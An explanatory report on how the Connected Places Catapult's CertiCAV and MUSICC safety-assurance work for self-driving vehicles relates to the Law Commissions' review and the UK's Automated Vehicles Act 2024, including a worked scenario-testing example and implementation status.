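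When the Catapult presented the work in March 2021, it said that DfT would build on the ideas (Connected Places Catapult, *CertiCAV Final Showcase*, 2021). However, the published disclaimer describes the project as a "thought-piece" that does not offer authoritative recommendations or final solutions, and states that the document does not necessarily represent the views of DfT or any other government body. CertiCAV is therefore good evidence of what DfT wanted to explore, but not of what it had decided.

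### Following a cut-in from rule to verdict

The example of a car cutting in shows how the parts could fit together. The numbers here are illustrative and are not the Catapult's.

The safety goal is to avoid a collision, even one that another driver would cause. Under the Highway Code, a driver should also drop back to restore a two-second gap if someone overtakes and pulls in front. A computer can't check whether a vehicle has followed this rule until someone decides how quickly it must drop back. A measurable requirement might be to restore the gap within ten seconds, without braking harshly unless that is the only way to avoid a crash.

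The tester finds the cut-in scenarios that match the vehicle's domain and generates a million concrete versions, with speeds and gaps distributed as they are in real traffic. If the other driver leaves a reasonable gap and the vehicle causes a crash, the system immediately fails the test. If the other driver cuts in recklessly, the tester records how severe any crash was and continues testing.

Suppose the regulator tolerates one injury crash of this second kind per million hours of driving, and a vehicle meets a reckless cut-in once every five hours. That is 200,000 cut-ins in a million hours, so the limit is one crash per 200,000 cut-ins. A system exactly at the limit would average five crashes in a million simulated reckless cut-ins. At the 5% significance level, zero crashes or one would show that the system is better than the limit, and ten or more would show that it is worse. Two to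 nine crashes would be inconclusive, and the verdict would then depend on who has the burden of proof.

### What the software showed

The Catapult also built proof-of-concept software to try out the method, and released the code as open source. Its March 2021 report for DfT's International Vehicle Standards team, *Getting safety metrics right for connected and autonomous vehicles*, presents the results. The software downloads scenarios from a database, runs them in a driving simulator and evaluates how each run went. There is no sign that DfT used it to approve a vehicle.

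Saigol, the project's technical lead, concluded that collisions and time-to-collision are inadequate measures on their own. Time-to-collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. If one car follows another five metres behind at the same speed, their time-to-collision is infinite, but the second car has almost no time to react if the first one brakes. Counting collisions leaves out near misses and can penalise a vehicle for a crash that no driver could have avoided.

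BSI's review gives another example when discussing a different safety model. A car that passes one metre from a pedestrian hits nobody, whether it is travelling at 3 or 30 metres per second, but the pedestrian would feel the difference. A test therefore also has to cover speed, safety margins and compliance with the rules. It should also check that the vehicle makes progress, because a vehicle that never moves would cause no collisions.

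### What CertiCAV left out

BSI found several gaps in CertiCAV. It had no requirements for security or remote operation, and it did not cover monitoring vehicles in service. The government commissioned separate work on monitoring from the transport research company TRL. That work complements CertiCAV because a simulation contains only situations that someone thought to include, or that a computer generated from them.

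HORIBA MIRA, the Catapult's partner on VeriCAV, covered more of the vehicle's life in its *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023). The framework includes monitoring after deployment to check the assumptions in the safety case, followed by remedies and changes to the vehicle or service. It also requires developers to define a "target operating domain", the actual place where the vehicle will run. This may differ from the operational design domain, which describes what the vehicle was designed for.

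CertiCAV's approach to a cut-in, where another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead, would start from a type of road, such as a motorway. HORIBA MIRA's would also require the developer to examine the particular motorway, including any junction where drivers often change lanes late. The Catapult had recognised in 2020 that early vehicles would be restricted to mapped areas, but it treated the map as part of the operational design domain. HORIBA MIRA separates the map from the domain, partly because a developer might otherwise pay to prove a vehicle safe in conditions that don't exist at any real location.

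Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, agree with the *CertiCAV Assurance Paper* that a vehicle can work as designed and still drive dangerously. But they find the CertiCAV paper's definition of behavioural safety too focused on specification and development, and say it lacks practical test methods. This criticism is a little harsh on the Catapult's work as a whole, since Myers and Saigol had published a scoring method and the CertiCAV team had built software to run tests.

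Liu and colleagues' proposal addresses two weaknesses in the Catapult's method. A scripted test starts with another car about to cut in, so it doesn't measure whether a vehicle would have avoided the situation by staying out of that car's blind spot. Liu and colleagues would add a second test in simulated everyday traffic, where such habits affect the result. The Catapult's method is also inefficient, because Myers and Saigol required the versions of each scenario to appear as often as they do in real life, so many runs are easy. Liu and colleagues make dangerous events more common in the simulation, then correct for this statistically to keep the estimated crash rate accurate.

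### The Catapult's part in technical standards

The Catapult also worked on the standards that such tests depend on. Through MUSICC it contributed to the first version of OpenSCENARIO, which belongs to ASAM, an international standards association for the car industry. According to *Catapult develops C/AV simulation standards* (Spencer, 2020), in September 2020 the Catapult was using its ASAM membership to help develop version 2.0. The Catapult said it was also working on two other ASAM standards, OpenLABEL and the Open Simulation Interface, and that this complemented its work for DfT and CCAV.

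The Catapult contributed to PAS 1883, a BSI specification that provides a common vocabulary for operational design domains. It sent the first draft of its own paper on these domains to the PAS 1883 steering group in March 2020. According to BSI's *Enabling safe CAV deployment*, its programme of standards for self-driving vehicles followed earlier research by BSI and the Transport Systems Catapult. The Catapult also sat on the steering group for BSI's *PAS 1881:2020*, a CCAV-sponsored specification for the safety cases that companies prepare before a trial.

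The Catapult was one of many contributors to these standards, so it is hard to say which parts came from its work. PAS 1883 was also used outside the Catapult's own projects. According to BSI's review, a World Economic Forum framework for regulators recommends defining the domain with standards such as PAS 1883.

### Is MUSICC in use?

There is no sign that any regulator uses MUSICC to approve vehicles. In May 2020 Myers and Saigol wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet used it in a real test of an automated driving system. According to the Catapult's project page, the project is complete, but the Catapult still maintains the code, and a demonstration version with a few example scenarios is available.

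The original ambition for MUSICC was much larger. In June 2019 British representatives presented it at the UN forum that sets international vehicle regulations. They proposed that the UN's Economic Commission for Europe host a scenario catalogue for regulators, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Multi-User Scenario Catalogue for CAVs (MUSICC)* (2019). France supported the idea, and Japan said the forum already shared the vision. Germany was interested but warned that setting up a database was difficult. The presentation was official and is listed under DfT and the UK in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN World Forum for the Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations*.

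In November 2023 the UK was still considering whether the UN needed its own scenario database. Other groups had already built databases, and nobody had decided who would maintain a UN one. WMG, the Catapult's partner on CertiCAV, had built one called Safety Pool with the company Deepen AI. There is still no common system, and the University of Warwick's *Projects and initiatives* describes scenario databases as fragmented and unable to work together.

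Scenario-based testing has done better than the catalogue. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as widely adopted. The Catapult is still working on it as a partner in CERTUS, a project with HORIBA MIRA and others. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, CERTUS deals with what to test, how to test it and when to stop.

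The plan at the UN is now to exchange information about scenarios rather than build a shared library of them. GlobalAutoRegs reported that a workshop on scenarios explicitly ruled out creating a catalogue or database. A new task force on sharing scenario information is due to hold its first meeting on 17 December 2026, according to the agenda published by GlobalAutoRegs.

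## From advice to policy and law

In 2018 CCAV commissioned a review of the law on self-driving vehicles from two independent bodies that recommend legal reforms to government: the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales, the Law Commission. Most of the main ideas in the 2024 Act come from their review. The Catapult responded to all three of the commissions' consultations, and the commissions quoted the team behind CertiCAV, the Catapult's safety assurance project, several times. But no published document seems to trace any particular provision of the Act to the Catapult.

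### Three consultations

The first consultation opened on 8 November 2018. Its questions ranged from safety approval to whether a self-driving vehicle should ever break the speed limit, mount the pavement or edge through a crowd of pedestrians. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission found strong support for a new safety assurance scheme. The second, in 2019, was about driverless passenger services. It drew nearly 2,000 pages of responses, according to the Law Commission's *Responses to consultation show future for self-driving passenger vehicles*. The third ran from December 2020 to March 2021 and proposed a complete system of regulation.

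The Law Commission's *Responses to the Automated Vehicles consultation 2018-19* lists 178 responses to the first round, including one from the Transport Systems Catapult. Connected Places Catapult is among the 109 respondents in *Responses to Automated Vehicles consultation paper 2* and the 117 in *Responses to Automated Vehicles consultation paper 3*. Together, the two Catapults submitted three of the 404 responses. Transport for London (TfL), the car industry's trade body SMMT, and the self-driving companies Oxbotica and Wayve also responded in all three rounds.

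The third response matters most here because it came from the CertiCAV team, whose research DfT was funding while CCAV funded the review.

### What the CertiCAV team said

*Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's analysis of the responses, gives the team's views on at least six issues.

One issue was how much time a person needs to take over driving. The Law Commissions proposed that the person in the driving seat, whom they called the "user-in-charge", should not have to watch the road and should only have to respond to a clear and timely request to take over. They thought the request should give the person at least ten seconds but could not say how much more. The CertiCAV team called the issue a "problematic area", and 27 other respondents raised concerns.

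The team also objected to approving an automated driving system separately from the vehicle. It said the software might work in several models, but safety depends on things such as sensor position and brake strength. SMMT, the developer Five AI and safety researchers at the University of York made much the same point. The York researchers added that even a car's paint can affect its radar. The government later described a self-driving feature as a function of the vehicle's technology, not necessarily a separate package of hardware and software. This description fits the advice of all four equally well.

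The Catapult had less success with its objection to a two-stage process. Under the Law Commissions' plan, a regulator would first approve the technology. The government would then decide whether the whole vehicle could safely drive itself, and whether it needed a user-in-charge. The CertiCAV team replied that designers must build a vehicle for one mode of use or the other, so the two stages can't be fully separated. HORIBA MIRA agreed, but 46 of the 74 respondents to this question supported the plan. The government kept a separate authorisation decision.

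The Law Commissions asked whether regulators should consult groups such as cyclists and pedestrians on test scenarios. The CertiCAV team warned that some scenarios these groups wanted might be redundant, because testing the same situation with two kinds of road user would be inefficient if a manufacturer had strong evidence that its system treated them identically. Other respondents wanted this repetition. The law firm BLM, for example, proposed running each scenario with men, women, children, older people, wheelchair users and a range of ethnic groups. The disagreement is partly about what counts as evidence of equal treatment, since a system may recognise some people less reliably than its developer believes.

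The team also said there was a "very real possibility" that regulators would approve vehicles that later proved unsafe. It wanted powers to require improvements, withdraw approval and update the standards. The Act contains powers of this kind, but the Law Commissions had already proposed a scheme for monitoring vehicles in use. Of the 65 respondents to the question about that scheme, 57 agreed and none disagreed.

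### How safe is safe enough?

The sixth issue was the safety standard. The Law Commissions asked whether a self-driving vehicle should be:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver.

The average across all drivers includes those who are drunk, drowsy or disqualified, so the competent and careful driver is a much stricter benchmark. Of the 89 respondents, 22 preferred it, 24 preferred the average driver, five preferred the standard based on fault, and the other 38 chose none of these.

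The CertiCAV team suggested combining the fault-based and average-driver standards. It thought fault might need a technical definition that a computer could check, instead of the existing legal one. Such a definition would be consistent with the Catapult's earlier work on automatic pass-fail criteria. The team called the competent and careful driver standard a "very high bar".

Five AI also worried that a developer might be unable to prove its vehicles met such a high standard before putting them on the road, which would delay their benefits. HORIBA MIRA had a similar concern, pointing out that nobody could have compared the accident rates of railways and canals before railways were running. It wanted to use the average driver as a guiding principle and to judge individual manoeuvres by stricter measures.

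Many respondents expected the public to forgive a machine less readily than a person. TfL wanted vehicles to be safer than a competent and careful driver, and to keep improving. It also warned against concentrating on motorways, because far more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than car occupants were killed or seriously injured in London.

In August 2022, the government chose the competent and careful driver as its standard for self-driving vehicles. British law already uses this standard to define careless and dangerous driving, so courts are familiar with it, but it doesn't give engineers a number they can test. The House of Commons Transport Committee's *Self-driving vehicles* (2023) criticised it as too weak and too vague, although the Catapult's team had thought it very demanding.

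### What the government took into CAM 2025

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles*, published on 26 January 2022, made 75 recommendations. The government replied in *CAM 2025* that August. It wanted self-driving vehicles to begin operating by 2025, in an early commercial market with a full legal framework and a British supply chain.

That timetable was too optimistic. The UK government's 2025 *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* acknowledged that no vehicles with automated lane keeping had approval for use on UK roads. This technology lets a car drive itself on motorways and was the only kind of self-driving with an established international approval standard.

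The legal programme lasted better. The Department for Transport (2022) accepted the central structure that the Law Commissions had recommended. Under this structure, a company would take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The user-in-charge would not be liable for the driving while the vehicle drove itself, but would remain responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seatbelts. A licensed operator would oversee any vehicle without a user-in-charge.

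DfT also made changes. It said regulators could limit an authorisation to the conditions for which the company had good evidence, such as allowing a vehicle to drive itself only in daylight if the company could not yet show that it was safe at night. DfT also decided that regulators should not always have to prove that the automated driving system caused a traffic offence. Evidence that the vehicle was driving itself could be enough for a sanction.

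The daylight example resembles the Catapult's work on operational design domains, but DfT attributed its thinking on these conditions to discussions with the Law Commissions. It also mentioned work with SMMT on guidance for users, and a proposal from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, for a committee on vehicle ethics and safety. It did not mention the Catapult when discussing the safety principles, authorisation, monitoring or passenger permits.

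*Connected & Automated Mobility 2025* (Department for Transport, 2022) quotes the Catapult's market forecast and cites its work on carbon emissions in an endnote. These are the Catapult's visible contributions to the paper, and neither concerns how to regulate safety.

### The Catapult's place in the parliamentary evidence

The House of Commons Transport Committee held an inquiry into self-driving vehicles while the government was preparing the legislation. On 26 October 2022 it heard from the RAC Foundation, SMMT and the transport consultant Nick Reed (House of Commons Transport Committee, 2022), then from the heads of Wayve and the founder of Oxbotica (House of Commons Transport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2022). Later witnesses included techUK, insurers, road-safety specialists and the transport minister Jesse Norman. None of these witnesses spoke for the Catapult.

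At an earlier inquiry, Sarah Sharples, a professor of human factors at the University of Nottingham, told a UK parliamentary committee that she was also a non-executive director of the Transport Systems Catapult. She introduced herself first as an academic, so her evidence can't simply be counted as the Catapult's advice.

### What the Act requires

In *CAM 2025*, the government had promised to legislate through a wider Transport Bill. Ministers instead introduced an Automated Vehicles Bill in the House of Lords on 8 November 2023, according to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024). The Bill became law on 20 May 2024.

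The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* begins with a test of whether a vehicle is self-driving. To pass, a vehicle must have a feature intended to let it travel autonomously, and must be able to do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

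The transport secretary can authorise a vehicle that passes. The authorisation identifies each self-driving feature, the places and circumstances in which it may operate, and whether it needs a user-in-charge. A car could have one feature that drives on the motorway with a user-in-charge and another that parks the car with nobody inside. SMMT gave this example when it told the Law Commissions that a single label for the whole vehicle would be too simple.

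To judge whether a vehicle is safe enough, the transport secretary must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The government must write these principles with the aims that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use will make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The second aim matters because self-driving vehicles could match good drivers and still increase the total number of crashes if they led to much more traffic.

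After authorisation, the government must monitor and report on how the vehicles perform. Regulators can demand information, investigate incidents and penalise companies. The UK Parliament also set out a procedure for changing, suspending or withdrawing an authorisation without the company's agreement.

The laws on taxis, private hire cars and buses assume a human driver, so a passenger permit lets a company run a self-driving service without complying with some of them. If the service resembles a taxi or private hire service, the local licensing authority must consent. When deciding whether to grant a permit, ministers must also consider whether the service would help them learn how to serve older and disabled passengers.

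### How the Act compares with CertiCAV

Some of the Act's provisions resemble the CertiCAV proposals, but many other advisers held similar views.

| Subject | CertiCAV's position | The Act | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving behaviour | Measurable requirements based on safety goals and road rules | Safe and legal driving, to an acceptable standard | Resemblance only |
| Operating conditions | Requirements depend on the operational design domain | Authorisation specifies places and circumstances | Resemblance; DfT credited talks with the Law Commissions |
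| Approval | Technical approval and mode of use can't be fully separated | A separate authorisation decision | Advice on record, but the government kept two stages |
| Safety standard | Combine technical fault with the average driver | Careful and competent drivers, plus safer roads overall | Advice on record; partial match |
| Vehicles in use | Powers to require changes or withdraw approval | Monitoring, sanctions and withdrawal | Advice on record, but the Law Commissions proposed the scheme first |
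| Levels of risk | Deployment Risk Classifications | No equivalent set of classes | None |
| Passenger permits | Outside the project's main subject | Permits for self-driving services | None |

The Act may most closely resemble the Catapult's work in how it deals with imperfect driving. The phrase "acceptably low risk" fits the Catapult's method of estimating how often a system fails and comparing that with a limit. The CertiCAV team had told the Law Commissions that statistical acceptance criteria might be useful. But engineers in many industries set limits on acceptable risk, and there is no sign that the Act's drafters took the idea from the Catapult.

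The main CertiCAV paper could have had some influence on the Law Commissions' final report, since it appeared seven months earlier, in June 2021, though after the third consultation had closed. The Commissions' analysis of responses cites BSI's review from the same month, which discusses CertiCAV at length. However, the passage they drew on was about a different idea, having each vehicle record a running commentary on what it detects and decides.

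Most of CertiCAV's ideas are also unlikely to appear in the Act, because the project was mainly about how to write and test technical requirements, which the Act leaves to regulations and guidance. A lack of resemblance therefore doesn't show that DfT ignored CertiCAV. Its ideas could still affect the detailed rules.

### Did the Catapult "help inform" the Act?

Connected Places Catapult (2025) made this claim in a news item about an industry award, without naming any experts or giving examples of their advice.

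There is a reasonable case for the claim. DfT commissioned CertiCAV to supply ideas for CAVPASS, the government's safety assurance programme. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles' *About us* lists both the Act and a programme of standards, testing and monitoring among the unit's achievements. A Law Commission speaker took part in the Catapult's 2019 symposium, so the two organisations had some direct contact during the review. The Law Commissions also wrote that the views discussed in their analysis had "informed the recommendations" in their final report. They meant respondents in general, but the CertiCAV team was among those they quoted.

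That last piece of evidence best supports the Catapult's wording, but it also shows how modest that claim is. More than 100 other respondents to the third consultation could say much the same. The Law Commissions chose the questions, wrote the proposals and spent about three years on the review. The law firm CMS, in its *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, describes the Commissions' recommendations as the basis of the Act. The government also departed from the CertiCAV team's advice on the safety standard and the two stages of approval.

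The claim is therefore probably true in the modest sense that the Catapult gave relevant technical advice to the people who designed the law, and they read it. A stronger claim, that the Act would have been noticeably different without the Catapult, would need evidence that has not been published. Officials may have used CertiCAV in internal work, for example, but the public documents don't show this.

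### Putting the Act into effect

Wright, Argo and Machin (2025), in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, reported that only the Act's general provisions came into force when it became law. The rest needed further legislation, and the government expects to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

*Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*, from the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV), lists the bodies doing this work: CCAV, DfT, the business department, National Highways and the agencies responsible for vehicle approval, driver licensing, and driving and vehicle standards. The Catapult is not on the list. CCAV says it also works with experts from industry and universities, and it has an expert panel that comments on the programme, so the Catapult could still contribute.

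CCAV also talks to other organisations. In July 2025, its staff discussed the programme with members of PACTS, a transport-safety charity that advises Parliament. Such meetings are a normal part of making regulations, and they make it harder to credit any one adviser with the result.

The government brought the passenger permits forward so that the pilots could start before the rest of the system was ready. London is an important test because TfL licenses taxis and private hire cars there, so companies that want to run similar self-driving services in the city need TfL's consent. The London Assembly, which scrutinises the mayor, published a report on self-driving vehicles in October 2026.

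Work on the safety principles has taken longer. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises a call for evidence that ran from 10 June to 1 September 2025. A consultation on draft principles followed and closed on 9 September 2026. In its comments on the principles, CIHT, the professional body for highway engineers, said it wanted vehicles from different manufacturers to behave consistently, because pedestrians and cyclists can't make eye contact with a computer. It also asked how regulators would certify software that might change through machine learning.

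The government has yet to decide what evidence a company must supply to get a vehicle authorised, which is the subject closest to CertiCAV. Two industry groups, AESIN and ITS UK, advised in their *AESIN x ITS UK Response AV Regulatory Framework* (2026) that an application should start with a structured analysis of hazards, tied to the vehicle's operational design domain. They also thought delivery robots and self-driving taxis in fixed areas were suitable for early use, because their operating limits and risks are easier to define. The Catapult had also based its safety work on operating conditions, but by 2026 this approach was widely accepted in the industry.
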